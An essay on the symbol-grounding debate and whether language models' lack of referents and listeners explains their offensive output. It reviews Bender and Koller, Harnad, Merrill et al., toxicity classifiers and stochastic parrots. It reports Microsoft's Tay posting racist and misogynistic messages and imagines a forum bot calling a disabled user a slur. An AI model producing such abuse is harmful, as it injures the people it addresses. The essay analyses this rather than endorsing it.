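# Grounding and offensive text in language models: does missing reference explain what they repeat?

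## What grounding means and how a language model learns

In linguistics and the philosophy of artificial intelligence, grounding is the connection between words and something beyond other words, either the thing a word names or a person who has to understand it. A language model is a program that learns to produce text by training on very large amounts of it. Critics of these models argue that text alone provides neither connection, and some add that this helps explain why the models produce insults, slurs and hate speech. Other researchers attribute such output to the training text and users' prompts. Still others think written language already carries a connection to the world because the people who wrote it had one.

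### Predicting the next word

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In *Language Model Behavior*, a survey of more than 250 studies, Chang and Bergen (2023) give the example of "preposterous", which might split into "prepo", "ster" and "ous". The model turns each token into a vector (a long list of numbers), passes the vectors through a stack of layers that mix in information from the surrounding tokens, and outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary.

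When a model trains on the sentence "She left the waiter a generous tip," it receives the first six words and might give "tip" a probability of 0.5 and "gift" 0.1, with the rest spread over thousands of other tokens. The training program compares this prediction with the actual next token and calculates a penalty, usually the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave that token, here −ln 0.5, or about 0.69. The program then slightly adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to make "tip" a little more probable after those words. If the probability rose to 0.8, the penalty would fall to about 0.22. Training repeats this over billions or trillions of tokens.

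During training, the penalty for a poor prediction depends only on the text, not on the things it describes or on whether a reader might object to it. If a forum post in the training data continues with a slur, training treats the slur as the correct prediction and makes it more probable in that context, as it would any other word. Words that appear in similar contexts also get similar vectors, as Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) explain in *The Vector Grounding Problem*. The vectors for "coffee" and "tea" are close because people write about coffee and tea in similar ways.

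The model writes by repeatedly forecasting the next token. After each forecast, a sampling procedure picks a token, usually with some randomness, and adds it to the text. The same prompt can therefore lead to a harmless continuation on one run and an offensive one on another.

A model with only this training is a base model. Companies then add post-training, which shapes how the model behaves with users. Chang and Bergen describe two common forms. Supervised fine-tuning continues next-token prediction on curated examples of good answers written by people. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people judge competing answers, a second model learns to predict their judgements, and training pushes the language model towards answers with a high predicted rating. The raters are a kind of audience, but their job is to grade answers, and they are seldom the people an insult would target.

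Some models also learn from pictures. One method trains a model to predict which images and captions belong together, so that a photograph of a dog and the word "dog" get nearby vectors. The assistants most people use today have had post-training, and many accept images. In its strict form, the critics' argument applies to a text-only base model. How much of it applies to these assistants is a separate question, and findings about one kind of system may not hold for another.

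### Two senses of grounding

The word "Paris" refers to a city, and the city is its referent. So, arguably, does a map of Paris refer to it. Coelho Mollo and Millière use the term referential grounding for whatever makes words, maps or internal states hook onto things in this way. (Engineers sometimes also call a model "grounded" when it looks facts up in a database. That is a different matter.)

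Psychologists who study conversation use "communicative grounding" for the way people work together to establish that they have understood each other. In *Grounding in Communication*, Clark and Brennan (1991) discuss a recorded exchange in which a man, Alan, asks a woman, Barbara, whether she and her husband have a car. She replies, "have a car?", he says yeah, and only then does she say no. Clark and Brennan argue, contrary to the standard account, that Alan had not yet asked his question when he finished the sentence. Until Barbara showed that she had understood, he had only presented some words to her. By their criterion, grounding succeeds when both people believe the listener has understood well enough for current purposes. Speakers look for evidence of this all the time, in a nod, a fitting reply or continued attention, and they change course when the listener looks puzzled or turns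 away.

A base model in training gets none of that evidence about its own output, although its training data includes many transcripts of people reacting to one another.

Deployed assistants do hold conversations, and Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding*, counted how often each side did this work in logs from two services running on OpenAI models. Users sought clarification in 6% of their turns and the assistants in 2%. Users also made nearly sixteen times as many follow-up requests as the assistants. The gap in clarification is weak evidence of a fault in the models, because a human who played the assistant in a comparison dataset also clarified in only 2% of turns. Users corrected misunderstandings much more often with the models, in 18% of their turns against 3% with the human, although the tasks differed between the datasets. The study provides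 little evidence about offensive text because the team used a version of one service's logs that excluded toxic conversations.

Better conversational habits would not guarantee better answers either. *Is That Clear?* (2026) warns that users who answer an assistant's clarifying question may feel understood, and so be less inclined to check its next response.

The two senses depend on each other in practice. Two speakers can attach the same word to different things, and Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that they have to sort this out by talking. But a model could have one without the other, and *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) observes that critics often conflate the charge that a model's words have no link to their referents with the charge that it has no communicative intent, meaning no aim to affect a listener. The difference matters for offensive words because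 a slur for a group and the neutral name for that group arguably have the same referent. If so, even perfect referential grounding would link the slur to the right people without explaining why it hurts.

### The dictionary and the room

*The Symbol Grounding Problem* (Harnad, 1990) is the classic statement of the referential problem. Harnad asks the reader to imagine learning Chinese as a second language using only a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary. Each entry defines unfamiliar characters with other unfamiliar characters, so the learner never finds out what any of them mean. Harnad thinks this is difficult but possible. Codebreakers have done something similar with ancient scripts because they could draw on a first language and experience of the world. In a harder version, the learner has only the dictionary and no first language, which Harnad thinks would make the task impossible. This version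 is also closer to the position of a computer that handles symbols purely by their shapes.

On Harnad's account, a word can be grounded without contact with its referent if it is described in words that are already grounded. Someone who has learned from experience to recognise horses and stripes can read that "a zebra is a horse with stripes" and then recognise a zebra at first sight. On this view, a vocabulary cannot consist entirely of words learned from descriptions, so some must be grounded directly in experience. Not every word needs a referent, however. In a later paper, *Language writ large* (2025), Harnad notes that one can point to a cat but not to an "if".

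Harnad's original target was software that followed explicit rules for symbols, and his 1990 paper proposed neural networks as a way to connect names to sensory input. Language models are neural networks, but text-only ones have no sensory input. Coelho Mollo and Millière therefore think an analogous problem arises for them, with vectors in place of symbols, though they argue that some models can solve it. Harnad is less hopeful about ChatGPT, which he says lacks the direct sensory and bodily contact that connects words to referents, although he is surprised by how well it performs. By his standard, a program could use "horse" flawlessly and still be ungrounded. Adding images and other inputs to a text model may bring only shallow understanding. *Will multimodal large language models ever achieve deep understanding of the world?* (2025) starts from this view, but it is so far more a premise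 than a result.

Harnad built on a thought experiment by the philosopher John Searle. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980) imagines himself in a locked room, following English instructions for matching Chinese characters by shape. His replies convince people outside that he speaks Chinese, though he understands none of it. He concludes that running a program is not enough for understanding. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* records many critical replies. The computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller later applied the concern to language models with a thought experiment about an octopus listening in on a telegraph cable.

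### Offensive text and toxicity scores

Offensive text includes insults, slurs, hate speech and demeaning language. The usual technical word is "toxicity". *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (Welbl, Glaese and colleagues, 2021) describes it as an umbrella term for such harms. Hate speech is narrower because it targets people over protected characteristics, whereas a toxic comment may only be rude. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) found studies that use a toxicity score to measure hate speech without acknowledging the difference.

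Models produce far too much text for people to read, so researchers use a classifier to judge most of it. For nearly a decade the standard one has been Perspective API, from the Google subsidiary Jigsaw. Jigsaw defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make people leave a discussion. To build such a classifier, developers collect online comments and ask several people to label each one. Welbl and colleagues trained a classifier for their own filtering to predict, from a comment's words, the share of annotators who called it toxic. If six out of ten annotators marked a comment as toxic, its target value would be 0.6. Once trained, the classifier can give any new text a score between 0 and 1.

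Welbl and colleagues read Perspective's score as the probability that a text is toxic, so a score of 0.9 does not mean a worse insult than 0.6. Hartmann and colleagues dispute this reading, partly because Jigsaw adjusted the scores to an artificial collection in which half the comments were toxic. In the 2021 experiments, human raters were more likely to find an ordinary model's texts toxic when the scores were higher. After strong measures to clean up the model, raters often disagreed with the high scores that remained.

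The best-known reason to distrust toxicity classifiers is that they can score harmless sentences as toxic because they name a minority group. In Jigsaw's own early tests, "I am a gay man" was scored as toxic. Welbl and colleagues relate the problem to the training comments, where words for such groups appear disproportionately in abuse, so the classifier treats the words themselves as signs of toxicity. Classifiers also tend to give higher toxicity scores to African-American English. These errors matter for any comparison between models, because a model that writes about gay people in a friendly way can score as more toxic than one that never mentions them.

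Jigsaw defines toxicity by what listeners do, but Perspective, the main measure of offensive output, scores each piece of text without information about who is speaking, to whom, or what came before. Like a language model, it has no access to listeners. Hartmann and colleagues report that it confuses replies to hate speech with hate speech and over-flags slurs that a group has reclaimed.

Old and new scores may not match because Jigsaw retrained the classifier without announcing every change. When researchers rescored one widely used set of prompts, the number classed as toxic fell by 49%. According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, the service remains active only until 31 December 2026, after which nobody will be able to repeat the measurements.

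### The claim and its three readings

The argument from missing grounding to offensive text has three steps:

1. A model trained only on text has no access to the referents of its words.
2. It has no access to listener responses, that is, to the answers, corrections, hurt or anger of the people it addresses.
3. Therefore it repeats offensive text.

"Repeats" is best taken broadly here. A model repeats offensive text when it reproduces insulting language or attitudes from its training data or prompt, whether or not it means anything by them. Even on this broad reading, both premises could be true without the conclusion following, and "therefore" can stand for different claims.

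The claim that missing reference explains offensive text might mean that missing grounding causes a model to produce that text. This is the boldest reading, but a lack of grounding cannot supply the slur itself, which must come from the training text or the prompt. A defender of this reading would need to show that the lack of grounding has an effect beyond that of the data and prompts, for instance that ungrounded models produce abuse even when both contain very little of it.

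Or it might mean that missing grounding removes a check on what the model repeats. A child who picks up a swear word from other children and says it at dinner learns from the family's reactions not to say it again. On this reading, a base model gets offensive words from its training text but lacks the reactions that would have taught it not to repeat them. The explanations from training data and from missing grounding can then both be true.

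The last reading, that grounding a model would stop or at least reduce its offensive output, doesn't follow from either of the others. Training on ratings from human judges might reduce slurs merely by penalising certain words, without giving the model a better grasp of referents or listeners. A model might also gain grounding without producing less offensive text, since a person who knows exactly whom a slur names, and has seen how much it hurts, may use it for that very reason.

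## The argument that text supplies neither referents nor listeners

The influential position paper *Climbing towards NLU* (Bender and Koller, 2020) claims that a text-only model has no access to referents or listeners, and argues that a system trained only on form cannot learn meaning, even in principle. Form here means anything observable about language, such as marks on a page, the bytes in a file or the movements of a speaker's mouth. Bender and Koller were objecting to researchers and journalists who had begun to describe models such as BERT and GPT-2 as "understanding" text. They did not focus on insults and slurs, which Bender took up a year later in a paper with other colleagues.

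### Meaning as a set of pairs

Bender and Koller define meaning as a relation, which in mathematics is a set of pairs. If E is the set of expressions in a language and I is the set of communicative intents, then

M ⊆ E × I

and each pair (e, i) in M joins an expression to something a speaker can use it to get across. "Nice haircut" belongs to at least two pairs, since people say it both to praise and to mock. To understand an utterance, on this definition, is to recover i from e.

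Communicative intents concern something outside language. Someone who says "Open the window!" wants a change in the room they share with the listener. An intent can also concern something abstract, like a bank account, or purely imaginary, and the speaker may be mistaken about it or lying.

A second relation, C ⊆ E × S, pairs expressions with their conventional meanings, which stay the same in every context of use. Linguists have competing theories of what conventional meanings are, and Bender and Koller don't choose between them. They require only that a conventional meaning can be interpreted, for instance by testing a sentence for truth against a model of the world, so C also connects language to things outside language.

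In conversation, a speaker starts from an intent i and picks an expression e whose conventional meaning s suits it. The listener works back from e to s, then uses what she knows about the situation and the speaker to guess i. That last step can take effort. Bender and Koller borrow an example from the psychologist Herbert Clark in which a photographer asks someone "to do a Napoleon", and the listener has to realise that this means posing with one hand inside the coat.

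Training text contains only expressions, the e's, and Bender and Koller conclude that it doesn't carry enough signal to learn either relation. This follows partly from their definition, because if meaning is a link between language and something else, text lacks one end of the link. The definition doesn't settle whether text carries enough traces of the missing end for a good learner to reconstruct it. They accept that models learn a useful reflection of meaning from such traces. But they call it hopeless to reconstruct people's intents from forms alone, and they tell a story to show why.

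### The octopus on the cable

Two English speakers, A and B, live alone on separate desert islands and send each other messages through an underwater telegraph cable. O, a hyper-intelligent octopus, taps the cable. O knows no English and can't visit or observe the islands, but it is very good at finding statistical patterns. After listening long enough, it can predict how B will answer almost anything A types. Then O gets lonely, cuts the cable and starts answering A in B's place, and the question is whether A will notice.

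Perhaps not, as long as A only wants to chat about her day. Small talk mostly serves a social function, so a reply needs to do little more than fit what came before.

Next, A invents a coconut catapult. She sends B detailed instructions for building one and asks for suggestions. O has no idea what "rope" and "coconut" refer to, and could not pick out a coconut if someone showed it several objects. But it has noticed that these words appear in similar contexts to "nail" and "mango", and that B often answered messages about those with "Cool idea, great job!", so it sends the same reply. A may well be pleased with the reply, but Bender and Koller argue that only she gave it meaning. People who write English usually mean something by it, so she assumed that her correspondent did too.

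Finally, a bear attacks A, who has a couple of sticks and begs for a way to turn them into a weapon. Bender and Koller think O must fail, because a useful answer requires accurately mapping words to real things, along with reasoning and some inventiveness. A would then discover the deception, if she survived the attack.

The catapult example illustrates the claim about reference, that O cannot connect "coconut" to coconuts. The bear example adds a prediction about behaviour, that a learner with only form will sooner or later write something a grounded speaker would not. Bender and Koller tried this prediction out on GPT-2, a text-only base model. Asked for help with a bear and some sticks, it replied, "You're not going to get away with this!" Given a more elaborate prompt, it suggested, among other things, punching the bear with a stick and running to the store. They also had it complete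 "Three plus five equals" five times. It answered seven, six, ten and five, and once gave no number. They thought such sums were beyond "any pure LM".

That prediction failed the same year, when OpenAI presented GPT-3. The model had the same kind of training on a larger scale, and it could add two-digit numbers almost without error after seeing a few worked examples in its prompt. Bender and Koller had argued that more text would not help, because people keep forming new intents and O would have to memorise infinitely many pairs of messages and replies. This assumes that a learner without meaning has to store its answers one by one, which is not true of a model that has learned a general method for addition.

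The claim that models lack referents can still be true despite all this, since an octopus that gave excellent advice about bears would still never have seen one. But that claim alone is less useful for explaining offensive text, because what a model writes is behaviour. If a model can do sums and give good advice without referents, its lack of them doesn't by itself predict that it will write slurs.

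### Programs that nobody runs

Bender and Koller also offer a cleaner example, from programming. The meaning of a Java program is easy to state as the function from its inputs to its outputs. In their thought experiment, a language model of any kind is trained, for any length of time, only on all the well-formed Java code on GitHub, with no compiler and no sample inputs or outputs. It is then asked to run a program and give the result.

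In a companion example, a model trains on English text and a very large collection of photographs, with nothing connecting the two. The tester then shows it a picture and asks how many of the dogs are jumping. Bender and Koller admit that both tests are ridiculous. Their point is that the tests are unfair because the training data lacks what they test for.

One objection is that code on GitHub includes unit tests, short pieces of code that check whether other code works. A test might set x to 3 and then assert that x equals 3. Since programmers mostly write assertions they expect to pass, these tests pair bits of code with their results, and a model might work out the rest of the language from them. Bender and Koller concede that this is conceivable, but they add that a developer would have to equip the model to recognise and interpret unit tests, which would give it partial grounding as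 well as form.

This reply is a large concession. Unit tests are text, and they appear in the data for ordinary next-token training. A model learns that verbs agree with their subjects without a developer's help, so it can presumably learn the pattern in unit tests the same way. Everyday language also contains something like unit tests. People tend to say things they believe, so a sentence such as "This cat is the cat that Mary owns" is some evidence that the two descriptions fit one animal.

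Bender and Koller also limit the argument in a way that later writers often overlook. They say it does not apply to systems trained on reading-comprehension questions, because such datasets specify how pieces of text relate in meaning. They also expect a model to learn something from dialogues that come with signs of success or failure, such as a listener's eye movements or emotional stress. Human ratings seem to belong in the same category, since they record how somebody took the text. If they do, the argument does not apply to most current assistants, which are trained on such ratings.

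### A proof about hidden numbers

In *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021) asked mathematically whether a perfect learner could get all of meaning from assertions, and proved one result supporting each answer.

In their model, every expression e has a value in a context κ, written ⟦e | κ⟧. In a language of simple sums, 2+6 has the value 8 whether it stands alone or comes before "+4". The learner does not read text. It has an oracle, an imaginary device that answers one kind of question perfectly:

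ℵ(e, e′ | κ) = 1 if ⟦e | κ⟧ = ⟦e′ | κ⟧, and 0 otherwise.

The learner can query an oracle about whether any two expressions have the same value in any context. The oracle represents the most that an ideal model could learn from unlimited text full of true assertions. The learner must use the oracle's answers to give each expression an internal representation. A separate procedure, which cannot consult the oracle, then takes two representations and a context and determines whether the expressions have the same value there. If the procedure is always right, the learner has emulated the language.

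The positive result covers languages in which an expression has the same value wherever it can appear, a property that Merrill and colleagues call strong transparency. To represent an expression e, the learner goes through all possible strings in a fixed order, checks whether each one equals e, and uses the position of the first match. If "4" comes first among the strings worth four, then "2+2" and "1+3" both get the position of "4". The search always ends because e itself is somewhere on the list. Two expressions get the same position exactly when they have the same value, so emulation succeeds.

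The negative result concerns languages in which context can change a value. Merrill and colleagues describe a family of small Python programs, each defining a function, leq(), that checks whether a number n is less than a constant M. The learner can see n, which varies from program to program. M is fixed within each language in the family and may be infinite, but the learner isn't told its value. The learner has to work out when leq() has the same value as True.

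If M is infinite, leq() is always true and the oracle answers yes to every query. The learner has to stop at some point, say after trying n = 10, n = 500 and n = 2,000. If M were 2,001 instead, the oracle would have given the same answers, so the learner would have formed the same representations. But at n = 5,000, leq() is true in the first language and false in the second, so the same representations cannot be right about both. However many queries the learner makes, setting M just above the largest number it tried creates the same problem, so no algorithm can emulate every language in the family.

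How much this supports Bender and Koller depends on the assumptions. The oracle gives the learner far more help than real text would, since it never errs and will answer about anything. But the standard of success is extremely strict, because a single mistake on a number of any size counts as failure. If n has an upper limit, as Merrill and colleagues note, the learner can find M by repeatedly halving the range, which takes about 20 questions for numbers up to a million. The learner fails because the secret number has no upper bound. Any learner limited to finitely many comparisons would fail in the same way, even one with eyes and hands.

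Values in this model also depend only on the surrounding text, whereas "the dog" refers to different dogs depending on where the speaker is. Merrill and colleagues expect this to make English harder to learn than code, but they say that they prove nothing about natural languages. Their positive result does not supply referents either, because the number that stands for "2+2" is only a place in a list. It shows that "2+2" and "4" match, and a learner could get every such match right without connecting it to anything outside the list.

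No one has yet proved that text is insufficient for understanding in general. In *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, Potts, Icard and colleagues (2021) found no definitive reason why future models could not understand language, but they thought it far from obvious that this kind of training would be enough.

### What children need

Bender and Koller's main evidence for the part of their argument about listeners is research on how children learn to talk. They use it to answer people who think text might be enough, who sometimes argue that children learn to talk just by listening.

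Some of the evidence concerns broadcasts. In 1976, Catherine Snow and colleagues mentioned in passing that Dutch children who chose to watch German television did not learn German from it. Patricia Kuhl later described an experiment in which babies growing up with English learned to tell apart speech sounds that matter in Mandarin after brief play with a Mandarin speaker, but not after exposure to Mandarin television or radio.

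The rest concerns joint attention, when child and adult attend to the same thing and both know it:

- **Baldwin (1995)** compared ways of hearing a new word. Toddlers of 18 to 20 months learned a label from an adult who was attending to the object with them, but not from someone speaking behind a screen.
- **Tomasello and Farrar (1986)** observed toddlers with their caregivers at 15 and 21 months. Those whose caregivers more often named whatever the child was already looking at had larger vocabularies.
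- **Brooks and Meltzoff (2005)** studied babies of 10 to 11 months, who took account of whether an adult's eyes were open when deciding whether to follow the adult's gaze. Babies who followed gaze more while making sounds themselves understood more words seven or eight months later.

The experiments by Kuhl and Baldwin are the stronger evidence because the researchers controlled how the children heard the language. Snow's remark about German television was not an experiment, and the other two joint-attention studies found correlations. In those two studies, children who picked up words quickly may have prompted more of this kind of talk from their parents.

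Television shows things while people talk about them, so it offers referents of a sort, but nobody on it responds to the child watching. If children learn little from it, then pictures may not be enough and interaction may matter more. That would support the argument about listeners more than the one about referents. The two are hard to separate in children, though, because a toddler often learns what a word refers to by working out what the speaker is looking at.

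Bender and Koller infer from these studies that machines shouldn't be expected to learn meaning from form alone either. The studies do remove the supposed example of a child who learns by listening alone, but the inference is a large step. A language model reads vastly more words than any child hears, so what a toddler needs at 18 months is weak evidence of what is possible with trillions of tokens. The studies also tested whether children learned sounds and labels, not how a child finds out that a word hurts, so they offer only an analogy for offensive language.

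### The parrot passage

*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) applies the argument to the text that models produce. Most of the paper covers other topics, including energy use and the difficulty of documenting enormous datasets. The passage that gave the paper its title begins by discussing readers.

Bender and colleagues write that when people communicate, they rely on common ground and keep track of what the other person believes and wants. Readers do this with absent authors too, forming a partial picture of whoever wrote the words, and they still do it when the author is a program. As an example, Bender and colleagues reprint a long answer in which GPT-3 gives a fluent, on-topic biography of the leader of a Russian mercenary group. On their account, the answer seems coherent because readers can't help treating it as something a person meant to tell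 them.

They then deny that such text is grounded in communicative intent, in any model of the world or in any model of the reader's state of mind. It can't have been, they argue, because the training data "never included sharing thoughts with a listener", and the machine has no ability to do so. They describe a language model as a system that haphazardly stitches together sequences of words from its training data, using probabilities for how they combine "but without any reference to meaning: a stochastic parrot". (Stochastic means involving chance.)

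Taken literally, the remark about training data is false. Web text includes many letters, interviews and forum arguments in which people share thoughts with listeners, who often reply. The remark makes more sense as a claim about the model's situation, since a base model in training gets no reactions to its own writing.

Even on that reading, the reason given doesn't fully support the conclusion. A recluse who had read a million arguments and never joined one might still form a good idea of which remarks make people angry. Researchers can examine a language model's internal states to investigate whether it forms anything comparable. Facts about the training data may make that seem unlikely, but they can't settle the question.

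In a footnote to the same passage, Bender and colleagues say that engineers can steer a model towards a particular style or topic, but deny that this amounts to communicative intent. One way to tell the two apart, they suggest, is to ask whether the system, or the organisation that deploys it, is accountable for the truth of its output. Later they add that accountability also matters for meaning, and quote the writer Maggie Nelson: "Words change depending on who speaks them".

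This seems right about offensive words, since people judge a slur partly by who used it. But accountability is weak evidence of what a model has learned, since a company could accept legal responsibility for its chatbot without changing a single parameter. The footnote therefore supports a claim about the social position of machine-written text, which is separate from the claim that the model has no picture of its readers.

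### Words, goals and participation

Other critics reach similar conclusions without claiming that learning meaning from text is impossible. In *Word Meaning in Minds and Machines*, the psychologists Brenden Lake and Gregory Murphy (2021) ask whether language models are good theories of how people represent word meaning. They think the models capture fairly well which words are similar but do badly on much else. In their view, the models depend too much on patterns in text and too little on the desires, goals and beliefs that people use words to express.

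On the psychological account they favour, a word points to a concept, which is part of what a person knows about the world. Suppose Marjorie says she can't come to a reception because of Fred, and then explains that Fred is her dog. Her listener understands at once because he knows that someone has to feed dogs and let them out. Similarly, when someone shouts "Watch out for the car!", the word "car" activates a concept that includes what cars look like and where they drive, so the hearer can spot the danger and jump back onto the pavement. Words connect to the world through these concepts, which connect to it through perception and action.

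Lake and Murphy contrast this with models such as CBOW, an early system that predicts a missing word from the words around it. CBOW stores a vector for every word. To fill a gap, it averages the vectors of the surrounding words and multiplies the average with the vector of each candidate w, which gives a similarity score sim(w, C) for the context C. It then turns the scores into probabilities:

P(w | C) = exp(sim(w, C)) / Σ exp(sim(w′, C))

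where the sum runs over every word w′ in the vocabulary. If the sentence is about someone biting into something juicy and putting it on a kitchen counter, "plum" and "orange" should score well. Everything in the formula comes from words, and it has no term for being hungry or wanting a plum. BERT and GPT-2, which Lake and Murphy also examined, combine context in much more sophisticated ways, but they too learned by predicting words from other words.

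They argue that a theory of word meaning has to explain at least five things people do with words, which a family dinner can illustrate. Someone looks at the table and says, "That knife is dirty," to describe what she sees. Someone else understands this as a request and fetches a clean one. She wanted a butter knife, so she asks for one, and her listener has to work out what kind of knife the two words together name. Then she tells the children that forks go on the left, hoping to change what they believe.

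The butter knife example is the most relevant to offensive language because the speaker starts with something she wants and looks for words to get it. Most insults start the same way, with a person who wants to hurt or humiliate someone and chooses a word to do it. A base model that produces the same word has not gone through that process, at least on Lake and Murphy's account. This bears on whether the model means the insult, but not on why the model produces it.

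The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and the linguist Elliot Murphy focus on reference. In a 2022 essay on three ideas from linguistics for AI researchers, they argue that language connects words to the world and that GPT-3's strings of words have no such connection. Their argument resembles the catapult stage of the octopus story.

Yonatan Bisk and colleagues set out five levels of experience in *Experience Grounds Language* (2020), which Bender and Koller cite with approval. The first two levels are text alone, first a limited collection and then the whole internet. The next three add perception, then acting in the world with a body, and finally social interaction. A base model is at the second level, and a model trained on captioned images reaches the third. An assistant trained on people's ratings is harder to place, because it has had a narrow kind of social feedback but may never have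 processed an image.

In *Large Models of What?* (2024), Abeba Birhane and Marek McGann argue that language is an activity people take part in, so no dataset could contain all of it. They therefore reject the idea that a model could progress towards it in stages by collecting more data. They describe the activity as embodied, participatory and precarious. It is precarious because speakers have something at stake and an exchange can go wrong. They think language models lack all three features and probably can't acquire them with their current designs. If they are right, ratings would not turn a model into a participant, because the model has nothing to lose when a conversation goes badly. But this is a demanding standard for being a speaker, and a model that fails to meet it might still learn from ratings which words to avoid.

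### Bender's clarifications in 2026

By 2026 the parrot comparison had become an "increasingly contested analogy" (Salvaggio, 2026, *🎯🦜*), and two of the people behind it published clarifications. In May, Bender posted *Stochastic Parrots: Frequently Unasked Questions* on Medium, where she wrote that the phrase describes what language models are and was never a hypothesis about what they can do.

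If the phrase only describes systems that produce text from the probabilities of word sequences, no test score can refute it, so it survives the common objection that models have since become too capable to be parrots. But it also predicts very little. It fits both a model that writes slurs constantly and a model that almost never does, so it cannot explain the difference between them.

In the same post Bender allows that models trained on images together with text may understand in an "extremely thin" sense. This is consistent with the 2020 example about jumping dogs, in which the model had photographs but nothing to connect them with words. Captions supply that connection. The understanding is still thin on Bender and Koller's definition of meaning, because a link between the word "dog" and pictures of dogs carries no information about what anyone wants when they say it.

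Both authors have also narrowed what the phrase applies to. *Emily Bender Sets the Record Straight on "Stochastic Parrots"* (AInauten News, 2026) reports that Bender told IEEE Spectrum in June that she had never meant it as a label for all AI, only for large language models that generate synthetic text. The forum post *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots* reports that her co-author Margaret Mitchell goes further, distinguishing language models from "AI systems", which she does not count as stochastic parrots.

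## How missing grounding is said to lead to offensive output

Writers who connect missing grounding with offensive text often make two claims at once. The production claim is that a model without grounding is more likely to write something offensive. The harm claim is that what it writes injures people, partly because they read it as something somebody meant. The two claims need separate evidence, because a model might write slurs for reasons unrelated to grounding, and those slurs could still hurt readers.

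Suppose Dana, who uses a wheelchair, posts on a town forum that she was late for work again because the ramp on the number 12 bus is broken. The forum's owner has set up a text-only base model to post replies under an ordinary-looking username. In the model's training data, people often answered complaints like hers with mockery, and its reply calls Dana a slur for disabled people. The production claim is about why the model wrote that word, while the harm claim is about what the word does to Dana and anyone else who reads it.

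### The parrot in the bar

The claim that missing grounding leads to offensive output is older than today's language models. In March 2016 Microsoft put the chatbot Tay on Twitter and withdrew it within a day because it had begun posting racist and misogynistic messages. In TechRepublic's *Why Microsoft's Tay AI bot went wrong*, the entrepreneur Louis Rosenberg said that Tay had "no idea what it's saying" and could not tell an offensive remark from a profound one. He compared it to a parrot in a seedy bar that picks up bad words without knowing what they mean, five years before Bender and colleagues made the parrot comparison famous.

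The commentary closest to a grounding argument was Live Science's *The Real Reason AI Won’t Take Over Anytime Soon*. According to the article, Tay had neither a lifetime of data about the physical world nor a human's many social interactions, so it was no surprise that Tay didn't understand what the Holocaust is, let alone why denying it is wrong. This explanation includes both premises of the grounding argument, that the model lacks both referents and listeners.

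Missing grounding alone doesn't explain offensive output, since a parrot that never hears swearing won't swear, even though it doesn't know what words mean. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy told TechRepublic that a system that learns from its users will reflect their behaviour, and that somebody has to teach it explicitly what is inappropriate, as people do with children. Bart Selman, also a computer scientist, told Live Science that Tay seemed to repeat phrases without any filter. He also said that the episode exposed a weakness in language comprehension, but a filter can block a phrase about the Holocaust even if the system doesn't understand what the Holocaust was.

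MIT Technology Review's *How to Fix Microsoft’s Offensive Chatbot Using Tips from Marvin Minsky* (2016) suggested that the chatbot lacked a different ability, and would have behaved better if it had noticed when users were trying to provoke it. This ability concerns people's intentions rather than the referents of words. A chatbot that had it might have refused to play along with a prank, even if it knew nothing about the history that made the prank offensive.

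### Socks and slurs

In 2022, critics applied the production claim to large language models. In *Three ideas from linguistics that everyone in AI should know*, Marcus and Murphy say they think AI researchers neglect reference, cognitive models and compositionality. They use "cognitive models" to mean internal representations of the things in a world and the relations between them, which a listener updates as a conversation goes on. Compositionality is the way the meaning of a whole phrase depends on its parts and their arrangement. They say the consequences of this neglect include models' difficulty in telling truth from falsehood and their struggle to avoid "perpetuating bias and toxic speech".

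Marcus and Murphy illustrate their case about falsehood with an answer from InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained further on human ratings. Asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, InstructGPT answered that some experts believe eating a sock helps the brain come out of its altered state. Marcus and Murphy argue that the system had no model of what experts believe, what a sock is or how digestion works, so it had nothing to check the sentence against. Whether or not this is right about InstructGPT, it explains how missing grounding could lead to false statements. The truth of a statement depends on how things are, and a system with no access to that can't check the statement against it.

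They list toxic speech among the consequences but give no such mechanism for it. The sock argument would apply to some offensive text, such as Holocaust denial or the claim that most wheelchair users are faking, because these are false statements about the world. It doesn't apply to the slur in the reply to Dana. The slur refers to the right group and Dana belongs to it, so a system that checked every statement against the facts could still call her that.

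Marcus and Murphy contrast language models with assistants such as Siri. In their view, these assistants connect words to things, because they turn "play the next song" into an action on an actual playlist. That ability would not stop an assistant from reading an abusive text message aloud.

A DeepMind survey of language model risks, *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2021), also explains falsehood and abuse differently. It attributes misinformation partly to how models learn, because the statistical methods are poorly suited to separating correct statements from incorrect ones. It attributes discrimination and toxicity largely to developers' choice of training text that includes harmful language. These attributions are expert judgement, not measurements, but they show that one can accept a grounding-style explanation of false output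 and a data explanation of offensive output at the same time.

### A check that a text predictor lacks

Defenders of the production claim could make a better argument, reconstructed below. None of the critics above puts it in this form.

Tom, a neighbour who is tired of complaints about the buses, might read Dana's post and think of the slur because he has heard it in many arguments like this one. But he knows that the word names people like Dana, foresees that she will read it and be hurt, and would rather not hurt her, so he writes something milder. A base model has no corresponding step, so when the same word becomes probable, the sampling procedure determines whether it appears.

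A formula makes the difference easier to see. Let p(w | C) be how readily a word w comes up in a context C. Let h be the hurt that the speaker expects w to cause this listener, and let λ be how much the speaker minds causing it. Then the chance that the speaker says w is proportional to

p(w | C) × exp(−λh)

A base model has only the first factor. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the slur comes up with probability 0.02 for both Tom and the model. The expected hurt is 5 for the slur and 0 for every alternative, and Tom's λ is 1. The model then writes the slur one time in 50, while Tom writes it about one time in 7,000.

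This mechanism for the production claim needs a qualification, because most of the people who wrote the training text had a check like Tom's. Slurs are rare in letters of condolence because the writers kept them out, and a model that learns to continue such letters will leave them out too. Through p(w | C), the model reproduces much of the writers' restraint, but it has no check of its own on how its output affects its reader. Someone who mocked a bus passenger in an old forum thread may have been writing for friends who found it funny, while the model's reply goes to Dana. If the reconstruction is right, missing grounding should do the most damage when a model's readers differ from the people its training text was written for.

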